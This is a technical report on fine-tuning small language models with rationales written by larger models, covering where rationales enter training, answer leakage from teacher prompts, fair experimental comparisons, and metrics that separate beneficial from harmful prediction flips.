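# LLM-written rationales in small-model fine-tuning: when they help, when they mislead, and how to measure both

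## What a rationale is and where it enters fine-tuning

A rationale is free text that sets out reasoning towards an answer. Since about 2022, researchers have had large language models write rationales for whole datasets to train much smaller models, on the theory that a model learns more from an explained answer than from the answer alone. Rationales help on some items, but on others they cause the small model to miss an answer it would otherwise have got right. A single accuracy figure combines both effects.

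TREC is a collection of questions that a model has to sort by the type of answer each one needs, such as an entity, a human being, a place or a number. One of the questions is "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" The correct category is human being, because TREC files a person's title or role under people. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained one copy of a small language model on questions and answers alone, and that copy got the category right. They trained another copy to write a rationale before answering. It wrote that the question "is about the position played by Willie Davis in baseball" and incorrectly chose entity.

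Everything in that rationale is true except its conclusion. It restates the question but misses the one thing that matters, the dataset's convention about roles, which the other copy had presumably learned from its labelled examples. Many bad rationales likewise make true observations that don't settle the question. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving an image. A vision-language model that had not been fine-tuned for the task had to judge whether the image would persuade people to "Make coffee at home". Its rationale correctly pointed to the coffee machine in a well-equipped kitchen and called the image persuasive, but human raters had found it unpersuasive.

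### The terms

In this report, a rationale is free text written by a large language model. In older work, the word often meant the words of the input that a human annotator had marked as the reason for a label. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) used rationales of that older kind and already advised concentrating on useful rationales over harmful ones.

A chain of thought is a step-by-step rationale that comes before the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write one by showing it worked examples or telling it to think step by step. Many papers use "rationale" and "chain of thought" interchangeably, but "rationale" is the broader term because a rationale can also follow the answer.

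The teacher is the large language model that writes the rationales, and the small model learns from them. "Small" is relative, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in a footnote in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*. In this literature, small models range from BERT, an encoder with roughly a hundred million parameters, to language models with about 13 billion. They also differ in what they can produce. An encoder with a classification layer reads text and picks a label, but it cannot write a rationale.

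Fine-tuning continues training a model that has already learned from a large amount of general text, using examples of one task. Label-only fine-tuning is the baseline that any use of rationales has to improve on. Each example is an input x and its correct answer y, with no rationale, and training adjusts the model's weights to increase P(y | x), the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

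People fine-tune small models on rationales mostly to reduce costs. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, replaced expensive hand-written solutions with step-by-step solutions from a very large model. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, noted that serving a single model of 175 billion parameters took at least 350 gigabytes of GPU memory, which few product teams could afford. They also hoped that rationales would reduce the need for labelled data, since one line such as "Area = length × width" carries knowledge that a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn. This kind of training is now called chain-of-thought distillation, and it can no longer be assumed to help. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found that it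 often leaves a recent small model worse than it was before the training.

### Where the rationale can go

Suppose a teacher wrote this invented rationale for the Willie Davis question: "A position is a role, and roles belong to people." It could be used in several places in fine-tuning.

| Arrangement | What the small model reads | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | What position did Willie Davis play in baseball? | Human being |
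| Rationale as input | What position did Willie Davis play in baseball? A position is a role, and roles belong to people. | Human being |
| Rationale as target, before the answer | What position did Willie Davis play in baseball? | A position is a role, and roles belong to people. Human being |
| Rationale as target, after the answer | What position did Willie Davis play in baseball? | Human being. A position is a role, and roles belong to people. |
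| Rationale as target, in separate examples | (a) Give the label: What position did Willie Davis play in baseball? (b) Give the reasoning: What position did Willie Davis play in baseball? | (a) Human being (b) A position is a role, and roles belong to people. |

**Rationale as input.** The small model reads the question and the rationale and only has to give the answer. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses a large model with frozen weights to write the rationale and trains a smaller one to answer with that text as context. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) added explanations to the input of BERT and three related models during both fine-tuning and testing.

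This arrangement requires a call to the teacher for every new question, for as long as the system runs, which is why Hsieh and colleagues rejected it. Since the teacher has to be called anyway, the system could simply use the teacher's own answer. The best reason to use the small model's answer instead is probably that the small model has trained on the correct labels, so it can learn where the teacher tends to go wrong. Seen that way, the small model is an add-on to the large one, and Hsieh and colleagues do describe the arrangement as a way of fine-tuning a large model with additional parameters.

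The effect of a wrong rationale in the input depends on the rationales the small model was trained on. If nearly all of them were sound, relying on them was the easiest way to get the answers right, so a bad rationale at test time can lead to a wrong prediction even though the model also sees the question. Training on some wrong rationales paired with correct answers teaches the model to rely on rationales less. Wang and colleagues deliberately strengthen the dependence by training the small model to make less confident predictions when the rationale has been perturbed. This makes the rationale a more faithful account of the prediction, but presumably also makes a wrong one more harmful. If the teacher saw the correct answers while writing the training rationales, the small model learns to rely on rationales of a quality it won't get in use, when nobody has the answers to give the teacher.

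**Rationale before the answer.** Ho and colleagues prompted their teacher model to think step by step, discarded every sample with a wrong final answer, and fine-tuned the small model to continue each question with the rationale and then the answer. *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), calls this order "pre-thinking" and describes it as the most widely adopted. At test time, the small model writes its own rationale without the teacher, and the user waits for all of it before the answer appears. Writing the rationale first lets the model break a problem into parts and use the intermediate results, which helps with multi-step arithmetic.

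The trouble shows up if one writes out what training optimises:

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

The first factor is the probability of the rationale r given the question, and the second is the probability of the answer given the question and r. During training, r in the second factor is the teacher's text. At test time it is the small model's own text, which can be worse. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch in predicting dementia from health records. The mismatch was even wider there because the teacher had seen the correct label before writing its rationales.

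So a wrong rationale can enter at two points. In training, a filter that checks only the final answer keeps flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right option. Ho and colleagues warn about this, especially for multiple-choice questions. At test time, the small model can make its own mistake in the rationale, which comes before the answer and shapes it. This happened with Willie Davis, and again with a news item about the computer company Sun Microsystems postponing a user conference. The rationale focused on the company's decisions, and the small model answered business when the correct topic was science and technology. Chen and colleagues add that small early mistakes can grow along a chain, and that the final answer sometimes does not follow from the reasoning.

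**Rationale after the answer.** In this format, the training target gives the answer first and then the rationale. In an example from *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024), the target for a physics question is the option letter B followed by a rationale beginning "Friction is higher on rougher". At test time, the small model can stop after producing the letter, so it needs no teacher or rationale and uses about as much compute as a label-only model.

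Learning to write a rationale after the answer changes the same parameters that produce the label, for better or worse, so a wrong rationale can still do damage in training. It cannot mislead the prediction on a given test item, because the label is already there when the rationale starts. If the model is allowed to continue, it justifies a choice already made, and a bad justification misleads the reader without affecting accuracy. The model does lose the chance to work through a problem before answering, so Chen and colleagues recommend this order mainly for small models on simpler reasoning. Su and colleagues see another advantage when the teacher was shown the correct answer, because the teacher also had the answer before it wrote the explanation, and the training order matches how the text was produced.

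**Separate training examples.** Hsieh and colleagues turn each item into two tasks and put a short prefix before the question to mark which one the model should do. The training loss is the sum

L = L_label + λ L_rationale

where λ sets how much the rationale task counts. Li and colleagues use a weighted average of the same kind and tune the weight on held-out data. They also vary what the rationale task asks for: the rationale alone, the answer and then the rationale, or the rationale and then the answer. In all of these they take the prediction from the plain answer task, so that the comparison with label-only fine-tuning stays fair. This arrangement copes well with gaps. When the teacher fails on an item, Li and colleagues can drop the rationale and keep the label, whereas a filter like the one Ho and colleagues use loses that training sample altogether.

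At test time the model only has to produce the label, so it needs neither a teacher nor a rationale. As when the rationale comes after the answer, bad reasoning can do harm only through the weights that the two tasks share. However, because the model produces the explanation and the answer in separate runs, they disagree more often than when the rationale comes first, according to Chen and colleagues. Someone who reads the explanation to check the answer may therefore be checking something unrelated.

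The arrangements also differ in whether a mistake can be blamed on a particular rationale. When the rationale is in the input, or the small model writes it before answering, one can read and judge the rationale that preceded each wrong prediction. When the model answers first, or the rationales are in separate training examples, no rationale precedes the prediction. If that model gets an item wrong that the label-only model got right, the error comes from the training as a whole, and it makes little sense to call one particular rationale harmful.

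### Why a gain in accuracy can hide harm

A beneficial flip is a prediction that is wrong without the rationale and right with it, and a harmful flip is the reverse. Over the same test items, the change in accuracy is the share of beneficial flips minus the share of harmful ones. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) gives this identity for two versions of a prompt, and it also holds for two ways of training a model. A gain of two percentage points could therefore come from beneficial flips on 2% of the items and no harmful flips, or from beneficial flips on 12% and harmful flips on 10%.

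The second case is plausible. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of made-up words in front of exam questions and asked each question many times. With gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, average accuracy changed by 0.0 points. Accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points after a correction for sampling noise, and the worst-hit tenth of the questions lost 19.7 points. The experiment involved no fine-tuning and the added text contained no reasoning, so it doesn't estimate the effect of rationales. But it shows that extra text can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others without changing the average. A rationale's content bears on the answer, so it has more ways to affect accuracy.

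Some of the flips between two trained models would occur anyway from a change of random seed, so the rationales don't account for all 10% in the made-up case. The flips that rationales do cause affect users whose questions the cheaper label-only model was already answering correctly. A team could recover that lost accuracy if it could tell beforehand which questions are better off without a rationale.

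## Generating the rationales and setting up the comparison

To find those questions, a team needs two sets of predictions on the same test items, one made with rationales and one without, and as few other differences between them as possible. The way the teacher writes the rationales can spoil the comparison before anyone trains a small model.

### Whether the teacher gets the answer

A teacher can write a rationale by working out the answer from the input alone (answer-blind) or by explaining a correct answer given in the prompt (answer-conditioned). Lee and colleagues used answer-conditioned prompts in their study of visual persuasion. For an image that human raters had found persuasive, the researchers told the teacher "This image conveys the intended message persuasively" and asked why. They ran seven such prompts on each of about 823 training examples, which gave them roughly 5,700 rationales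 from each teacher.

Showing the teacher the correct answer gives every training item a rationale that ends in that answer. It also lets the teacher look for a reason behind labels it would not have guessed. For example, TREC labels a baseball position as a human being, which a teacher without the answer may have no way to predict.

Some prompts supply the label but forbid the teacher to repeat it. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), the teacher had to justify the correct label in two to five sentences without writing "yes", "no", "true", "false" or a synonym. The argument still favors one label, so a paragraph that lists only an image's failings reveals the label "unpersuasive" without using the word.

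The teacher must write rationales for test items without seeing the answers, whether or not it sees them for training items. Otherwise the label passes through the teacher's prompt and rationale into the small model's input, and the accuracy score partly measures how well the small model can extract the label from the rationale. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, gave the same warning about explanations written by people, which tend to reveal the label. An apparent improvement in the model may then only reflect a person having labelled the test set.

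The experiments of Dhaini and colleagues have this problem. Their prompts for both datasets contain the correct label as a number, along with an instruction not to hint at it. They then used five-fold cross-validation, in which every item is a test item once, so the small models were tested with explanations the teacher had written while seeing the answer. Some of the measured gain may come from useful reasoning, but a deployed system could not reproduce this set-up because the correct label would be unknown. Validation rationales also need to be written without the label, since a team that tunes on answer-conditioned rationales will pick the settings that best copy the answer from them.

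When the small model writes its own rationale at test time, the teacher isn't involved, so the answer can't leak this way. Training on answer-conditioned text can still hurt the small model. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the visual-persuasion one) reports a loss of about 16 points on a mathematics benchmark.

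### What a 92% similarity leaves open

In their visual-persuasion study, Lee and colleagues checked whether the label had changed what the teachers wrote. They had the same four teachers judge the images again without the label, kept the cases the teachers got right, and compared the two rationales for each. The rationales were similar in meaning, averaging 91.6% on SBERT and 91.8% on BERTScore. Their wording overlapped much less, averaging 40.3% on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Lee and colleagues concluded that the label may have little influence on a rationale's content when the teacher would have been right without it.

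It is easy to read too much into the 92%. BERTScore gives high marks to almost any two English sentences, so there is a rescaled version on which unrelated sentences score about zero. The average on that scale was 51.4%. If b is the raw score of unrelated text, then

rescaled = (raw − b) / (1 − b)

b = (0.918 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) ≈ 0.83

So unrelated text would have scored about 83%, and 92% is only about halfway between that and the score for identical text. These pairs would also be expected to score higher than unrelated text, since both rationales described the same image and defended the same verdict.

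The 92% covers only correct cases, so it leaves out the images the teacher would have judged wrongly. Those matter most because they are the reason people show the teacher the label, and showing it makes the teacher argue for the opposite of what it would have concluded.

A similarity score is also a poor measure of how a text reaches its conclusion. In the mathematics experiment, Lee and colleagues took answer-conditioned solutions that stated the answer early and deleted the line where it first appeared, about 1.4% of the text. Retraining on the shortened solutions recovered most of the lost accuracy, though a deletion that small would hardly change a similarity score.

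A more direct check is to plant a wrong answer in the teacher's prompt and see whether the teacher argues for it. When *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) did this, teachers that normally received the correct answer reached the planted answer roughly four to five times as often as a teacher with no answer in its prompt, which could reach it only by mistake.

In a second test, the visual-persuasion team edited the evidence cited in the rationale out of each image. The teacher's confidence in its verdict fell in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% after irrelevant edits, so the cited evidence had some bearing on the teachers' judgements. But this test also used only images that the teachers had judged correctly, and the team says it cannot rule out that the rationales were justifications after the fact.

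### How many samples, and what to do with the wrong ones

A teacher model that isn't shown the answer will sometimes be wrong, so researchers usually sample more than once and keep a rationale that reaches the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to ten attempts at each item and went through each dataset until they had 20,000 rationales. The mathematics team sampled two solutions per problem and kept the first correct one.

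With ten tries per item, a teacher can often reach the right answer by luck. If it is right with probability p on each independent try, the item enters the training set with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. For a teacher guessing among four options, p is 0.25 and the item gets in 94% of the time, with a rationale that reached the right answer by chance. For a teacher that is right one time in five, the figure is 89%.

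Discarding wrong rationales from the training set causes a problem when the rationale is part of the small model's input. Suppose the teacher is right on 80% of items at the first try. After the wrong rationales are discarded, every rationale in training reaches the correct answer, so the small model can get a perfect score by copying that answer. At test time the team can't discard the wrong rationales, because that would require knowing the correct answers. The small model still copies, so its accuracy falls to 80%.

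If the team had kept the wrong rationales, copying would have been only 80% accurate in training too. For this arrangement, the training rationales should therefore come from the same process as the test rationales, with the same prompt, the same number of samples and no filter that requires the answer.

Discarding wrong rationales is easier to defend when the small model learns to write the rationale itself, because pairing a wrong rationale with the correct answer would teach it to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. The drawback is that the filter removes hard items first. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on all 1,000 reasoning texts it had collected with training on the 421 that reached a correct answer. The full set did better on two sets of competition problems, scoring 50.0% against 43.3% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% against 33.3% on the other. The filter had mostly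 removed long attempts at difficult problems. This is weak evidence that wrong rationales are useful, though, since the full set was also more than twice as large. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so the gap there is two problems.

*The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) describes other ways to choose training examples, such as keeping the items that the small model gets wrong or having another language model grade each rationale. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) deliberately collects wrong rationales and trains the small model to correct them.

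### Five conditions

Once the rationales are written, a team can set up five conditions. These require only three kinds of training run because conditions C and D reuse the models from A and B.

| Condition | What the small model trains on | What it gets at test time |
|---|---|---|
| A. No rationale | Question, answer | Question |
| B. Rationale as input | Question with rationale, answer | Question with rationale |
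| C. Rationale added at test | Nothing new: the model from A | Question with rationale |
| D. Rationale removed at test | Nothing new: the model from B | Question |
| E. Rationale as target | Question, then rationale and answer to write | Question |

Comparing A with B measures the effect of the whole pipeline, including training, which is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to pay for a teacher model.

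A and C use the same small model and differ only in the input text, so with deterministic decoding every changed prediction comes from that text. But the label-only model was fine-tuned without rationales, so C also measures how it handles an unfamiliar kind of input.

Comparing B with D measures how much a model trained with rationales depends on having one, and predicts what will happen if the teacher is unavailable. Comparing A with E measures the effect of learning to write rationales when no teacher is available at test time.

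In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) ran versions of all five with explanations written by people. The accuracies below are for T5-base, a small text-generating model. CoS-E and ECQA contain multiple-choice commonsense questions, and e-SNLI contains sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | A | B | C | E |
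|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.5% | 87.8% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| ECQA | 57.2% | 98.9% | 74.6% | 51.3% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 98.1% | 67.6% | not run |

The annotators were explaining answers they already had, so the B column says little about what an answer-blind teacher could achieve. The numbers are still useful for seeing how the conditions come apart. On e-SNLI, explanations raise accuracy by 7.4 points if the model trains with them and lower it by 23.1 points if they first appear at test time. The two results fit together:

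B − A = (C − A) + (B − C)

7.4 = −23.1 + 30.5

The model gains those 30.5 points by learning to use explanations. Much of the drop in C came from sentence pairs where neither relation holds. Yao and colleagues suspect that the negations and counter-examples in those explanations confused the model, which had never trained on them.

They also add the two comparisons into one score, (B − A) + (C − A), which is −0.157 for e-SNLI. They caution that a negative score doesn't mean the explanations are useless. A team choosing between systems would do better to look at the two terms separately, because it will never deploy C if it can train B.

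In D, models trained with explanations did worse than label-only models on CoS-E and ECQA when the explanations were removed at test time. A team that deploys B should therefore keep the model from A as a fallback.

The baseline for condition E should be the label-only model answering directly, as it was trained to do. Asking it to write a rationale first would make both models produce the same kind of output, but it can also lower the baseline's accuracy. When the visual-persuasion team did this, the label-only models lost between 5.5 and 9.4 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), and one of the four skipped the rationale in 86% of cases. The lower baseline makes the gain from rationale training look large. The rationale-trained Qwen model reached 75.1%, compared with 69.1% for the label-only model when it had to write a rationale and 74.6% when it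 answered directly.

The comparison of the five conditions should also include the teacher's accuracy on the same test items, computed from the answers its test rationales reach. The small model in B is worth keeping only if it beats that number. Kajitsuka and colleagues plot the teacher's accuracy as a "ceiling", but a small model trained on correct labels can exceed it.

The other baseline is the small model's accuracy before any fine-tuning, provided it can already do the task. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 82% on an object-counting test before fine-tuning and between 40% and 56% afterward, depending on which of four teachers wrote the rationales. Comparing only the teachers would have identified the best of the four without showing that accuracy fell with all of them. This baseline makes no sense for BERT, because its classification layer starts out random.

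### What to hold equal

**Training items.** Filtering out wrong rationales shrinks the training set for E, but the label-only model, A, could still use every item. Training A on only the items that pass the filter isolates the effect of the rationale text, while training it on all the items shows what a practitioner would get without rationales. Both are worth running, because the difference can be large. In a comparison of teachers, Kajitsuka and colleagues found that keeping only the items both teachers solved cut the stronger teacher's data from 1,928 examples to 1,684 and lowered the average accuracy of the small models trained on it by 3.6 points.

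The number of training steps can also differ. With seven rationales per item, one pass through the data contains seven times as many examples as a pass through the labels. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch largely explained an apparent success of an earlier method that mixed rationales from two teachers. The method used batches ten times as large as the baseline's over the same number of passes, so it made a tenth as many weight updates. When the baseline also used the larger batches, it did as well as the method or better.

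**Tuning.** A label-only example asks the model to produce a few tokens, while a rationale may run to hundreds, so the same learning rate can suit one and not the other. Each condition needs its own search, with the same range of settings and number of attempts. Zhu and colleagues started with identical settings, then searched learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and two to six epochs on three datasets. The search did not change whether rationales helped or hurt on any of the three. Settings should be chosen using validation data. The visual-persuasion team held back a tenth of its training set to choose the number of epochs, then retrained on the whole set. Dhaini and colleagues instead fixed a learning rate for each encoder and always trained for ten epochs, on fewer than 700 examples at a time. If a label-only model were still undertrained after ten epochs, explanations would have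 more room to help.

Zhu and colleagues drew ten outputs per question at a temperature of 0.8 and took the most common answer, for models with and without rationales. Voting is probably more useful for the models with rationales, because ten draws from a label-only model mostly return its most likely label, while ten different rationales can lead to different answers. It also requires generating ten rationales for every answer. A comparison should therefore report results from a single output per question alongside the voted results.

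The limit on output length also affects the comparison. In the mathematics experiment, the gap between the two trained models was largest when each answer had to fit in about 8,000 tokens, and smaller but still present at 32,768. Outputs without a readable answer should count as wrong in every condition, and their rate should be reported separately.

**Input length.** BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, or very roughly 2,000 characters of English. Explanations in e-SNLI average 16 tokens and fit easily, but a typical answer-blind solution in the mathematics experiment ran to nearly 25,000 characters. If the software cuts long inputs from the end and the rationale comes first, the question is lost and the model must answer from the rationale alone. If the question comes first, the rationale loses its ending, which often contains the conclusion. When the small model learns to write the rationale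 before the answer, a length limit in training can cut off the answer.

It helps to set separate length limits for the question and the rationale and to count how many items lose text. If questions must be shortened to fit the rationale, rerunning A on the shortened questions will show how much this lowers accuracy. Two sets of rationales can also differ in length. To control for this, the mathematics team cut each answer-blind solution to the length of its answer-conditioned partner. Accuracy barely changed, so length did not explain the gap between the two sets.

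### Checklist

1. Split the data before the teacher writes anything, and take any worked examples for its prompt from the training items.
2. Remove the correct answer from every prompt for validation and test items. Search the saved prompts for it.
3. For rationale as input, generate training and test rationales in the same way, wrong ones included.
4. For rationale as target, record how many items the filter removes, and run the label-only model on both the full and the filtered set.
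5. Save the answer that each test rationale reaches, and work out the teacher's accuracy from it.
6. Run A, B, C and D if the rationale goes into the input, and A and E if the small model writes it. Add the untrained small model where it can do the task.
7. Give each condition the same tuning budget, and choose settings on validation data only.
8. Match the number of weight updates, or report it.
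9. Use the same answer-reading code and output limit everywhere, and count unreadable answers as wrong.
10. Check a sample of inputs after trimming to make sure the question is still there.
11. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, and include control texts that could expose a leaked answer.
12. Keep every prediction, item by item. Nobody can recover flips from two accuracy figures.

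## Sorting rationales into beneficial, harmful and neutral

A team that has saved every prediction can compare the answers made with and without rationales question by question. In an invented test set of 1,000 questions, the label-only model gets 780 right and the model that uses rationales gets 810 right. Each question falls into one of four cells, depending on whether each model answered it correctly.

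| | Right with the rationale | Wrong with the rationale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 720 (neutral) | 60 (harmful) | 780 |
| **Wrong without it** | 90 (beneficial) | 130 (neutral) | 220 |
| **Total** | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

A rationale is beneficial if it changes the model's answer from wrong to right, harmful if it changes the answer from right to wrong, and neutral if correctness stays the same. Here, 90 rationales are beneficial, 60 are harmful and 850 are neutral.

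These labels describe a rationale's effect on the small model's prediction, which may not match the quality of its text. A sound rationale is harmful if it leads the model to a wrong answer, and a careless one is neutral if the model gets the question right anyway.

The table can compare any two of the five conditions. If both sets of predictions come from the same small model, as with A (no rationale) and C (rationale added at test), the rationale text accounts for all 60 harmful flips. If they come from separately trained models, as with A and B (rationale as input), some of the flips may come from the training itself.

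### Three kinds of neutral

The 850 neutral rationales include three different outcomes. The model was right both times in 720 cases, gave the same wrong answer twice in 100, and swapped one wrong answer for another in 30.

When the model was right both times, the rationale was unnecessary for accuracy, though the team still paid for it. A repeated wrong answer has at least two possible causes. The small model may have failed to use a good rationale, or the rationale may have supported the mistake the model was already making. Someone has to read the rationales to identify the cause.

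A change from one wrong answer to another suggests that the rationale influenced the model. For example, the model might label a TREC question about a person as entity without the rationale and as place with it. Accuracy stays the same, but the change may matter in an application where some mistakes are worse than others. Such a change can't happen on a yes-or-no task, where each question has only one wrong answer.

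For this reason, *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a paper on models that correct their own answers, defines an answer-change rate alongside the rates of wrong-to-correct and correct-to-wrong flips. In the invented example, 180 answers change (90 + 60 + 30), but only 150 change in correctness. Code that compares free-form answers should treat "0.5" and "1/2" as the same answer, or it will count changes that never happened.

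Other three-way sortings don't always use the same categories. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, asked people a question, showed them a rationale from a language model and asked again. They called a rationale "useful" if people went from wrong to right, "unsure" if people were right both times, and "not useful" if people were wrong at the end, whatever they had answered before. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, 18% of the rationales were useful, 47% were unsure and 35% were not useful. The 35% includes both rationales that misled people and rationales that failed to help them. In the invented example, this scheme would label 190 rationales "not useful", although only 60 of them turned a right answer into a wrong one.

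### The rates

| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful flips over all items | harmful ÷ all items | 60 / 1,000 = 6.0% |
| Beneficial flips over all items | beneficial ÷ all items | 90 / 1,000 = 9.0% |
| Net effect | (beneficial − harmful) ÷ all items | 30 / 1,000 = +3.0 points |
| Harmful flips over items previously right | harmful ÷ right without the rationale | 60 / 780 = 7.7% |
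| Beneficial flips over items previously wrong | beneficial ÷ wrong without the rationale | 90 / 220 = 40.9% |

The rates over all items subtract to give the change in accuracy. The other two rates show the risk and the opportunity separately: rationales cost this model 7.7% of the answers it already had right and gained it 40.9% of the answers it had wrong. Those two can't be subtracted from each other, because their denominators differ. If A₀ is the accuracy without rationales, the net effect is

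net = (1 − A₀) × (gain rate) − A₀ × (loss rate)

0.030 = 0.22 × 0.409 − 0.78 × 0.077

So the more accurate the label-only model is, the more correct answers rationales can spoil and the fewer wrong answers they can fix. If the two rates stayed at 40.9% and 7.7%, the net effect would turn negative once the label-only model passed about 84% accuracy. The rates would probably change, though, because the questions that a better model still gets wrong tend to be harder.

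Measurements on real models show the same arithmetic. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) had 15 language models answer exam questions from the benchmark MMLU, first directly and then with step-by-step reasoning. They did no fine-tuning. Reasoning corrected 36.5% of Qwen 14B's wrong answers and 38.1% of LLaMA 70B's, and it made 7.3% and 7.2% of their right answers wrong. These rates are nearly equal, but accuracy rose 3.6 points for Qwen 14B and only 1.3 for LLaMA 70B, mostly because Qwen 14B started lower, at 75.2% against 81.1%.

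Papers use similar names for different calculations, so it's worth checking the denominator before comparing numbers. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, define "flip rate" as flips in both directions divided by all items, which would be 15.0% in the example. They needed this measure because when they edited logic puzzles without changing the correct answers, accuracy barely moved even though individual items kept switching between right and wrong.

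*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides harmful flips by beneficial ones to find the point where longer reasoning starts to do more harm than good. In the example, the ratio is 60/90, or 0.67. A ratio above 1 means that accuracy fell, but the ratio doesn't show the size of the change, since 2 harmful flips and 3 beneficial ones also give 0.67. The paper also compares each reasoning length with the next, so one problem can flip several times and the counts aren't shares of items.

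The two rates sometimes come from different sets of items. *When Interpretations Persist* (2026), a study of gaze-aware assistants that reuse stored interpretations, measures harmful flips on 648 cases in which all three retrieved predictions were wrong and helpful flips on 714 cases in which all three were right. This is a good way to study how wrong and right context affect a model, but the difference between the two rates isn't a change in accuracy.

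### Where the term "negative flip" comes from

Much of this vocabulary comes from work on software updates. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied what happens when a company replaces an image classifier with a newer one. They described photo software whose new version makes mistakes on old pictures that the previous version had handled correctly. Even if the new version makes fewer mistakes overall, its users experience each new mistake as a step backward. Yan and colleagues called these cases negative flips and defined the negative flip rate over N test items:

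NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(new prediction wrong and old prediction right)

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the label-only model is the old model and the model that uses rationales is the new one, the formula gives the rate of harmful flips over all items, which is 6.0% in the example. Positive flips correspond to beneficial flips.

A model with lower error can still have negative flips. When Yan and colleagues compared AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the much more accurate ResNet-152, 3% of the images were negative flips.

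A model that makes few mistakes can't have many negative flips, which makes the rate hard to compare across tasks. Yan and colleagues therefore also divide the rate by what it would be if the two models' mistakes were independent. In the example, this relative rate is 0.06 / (0.78 × 0.19), or about 40%. So the model with rationales lost about 40% as many right answers as it would have if its mistakes were independent of the label-only model's.

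*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) instead divides negative flips by all the new model's errors. This ratio, called the negative flip impact, is 60/190, or 31.6%, in the example. Nearly a third of the mistakes made by the model trained with rationales are therefore ones the label-only model didn't make. Cai and colleagues found a similar share, 25%, when they moved a parser for spoken-assistant requests from a smaller pre-trained model to a larger one. The parser's accuracy rose by 1.3 points, and its negative flip rate was 3.3%.

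Unlike users of updated software, who may remember that the old version worked, users of a model trained with rationales may never have seen the label-only answers. They are less likely to complain about harmful flips, so the team has to look for those flips.

### What two accuracies can show

Many papers publish only the accuracy without rationales, A₀, and the accuracy with them, A₁. The difference, A₁ − A₀, is a common measure of rationale quality. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) uses it with the correct labels as the prediction target. For a single item, the difference is +1 if the rationale is beneficial, −1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is neutral. The average over all items is the net effect.

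That average hides the harmful share, but the two accuracies do put limits on it. Let h be the share of all items that are harmful flips and b the share that are beneficial. Then

b − h = A₁ − A₀

Since b can't be negative, h must be at least A₀ − A₁, and h can't be negative either. Each harmful flip was a right answer without the rationale, so h can't exceed A₀. It's also a wrong answer with the rationale, so h can't exceed 1 − A₁. Together,

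max(0, A₀ − A₁) ≤ h ≤ min(A₀, 1 − A₁)

If rationales raise a model's accuracy from 78% to 81%, the harmful share can be anywhere from 0 to 19%. On 1,000 questions, the rationales could fix 30 answers and break none, or they could fix 220 and break 190, with no question wrong both times. Both cases give the same two accuracies, so a reader can't tell from a published three-point gain how often the rationales mislead the model.

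If accuracy falls, the lower limit on harmful flips is above zero. In one test from *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), generated rationales lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 43.9%, so at least 13.1% of the items were harmful flips, and up to 56.1% could have been.

Statisticians have the same problem with medical treatments and website changes. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a test in which half of the users click on a page whether they see the old version or the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half of the users and put off the other half. The paper proves that limits of this kind are the tightest that the data allow. Nobody can fill in the full table for patients, because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it, but a model can answer the same question under both conditions. Anyone who has computed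 the two accuracies already has the predictions, so publishing the full table would add only one line.

When only the accuracies are available, there are two ways to narrow the range.

Kallus shows that the limits on the harmful share get tighter when they are calculated within subgroups and then combined. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, reasoning raised Qwen 3B's accuracy on MMLU from 60.9% to 63.0%, which allows a harmful share between 0 and 37%. But accuracy on political science fell by 7.1 points, so at least 7.1% of the political science questions went from right to wrong. Yang and colleagues also published the full split, in which 14.1% of all questions went from wrong to right and 12.0% from right to wrong.

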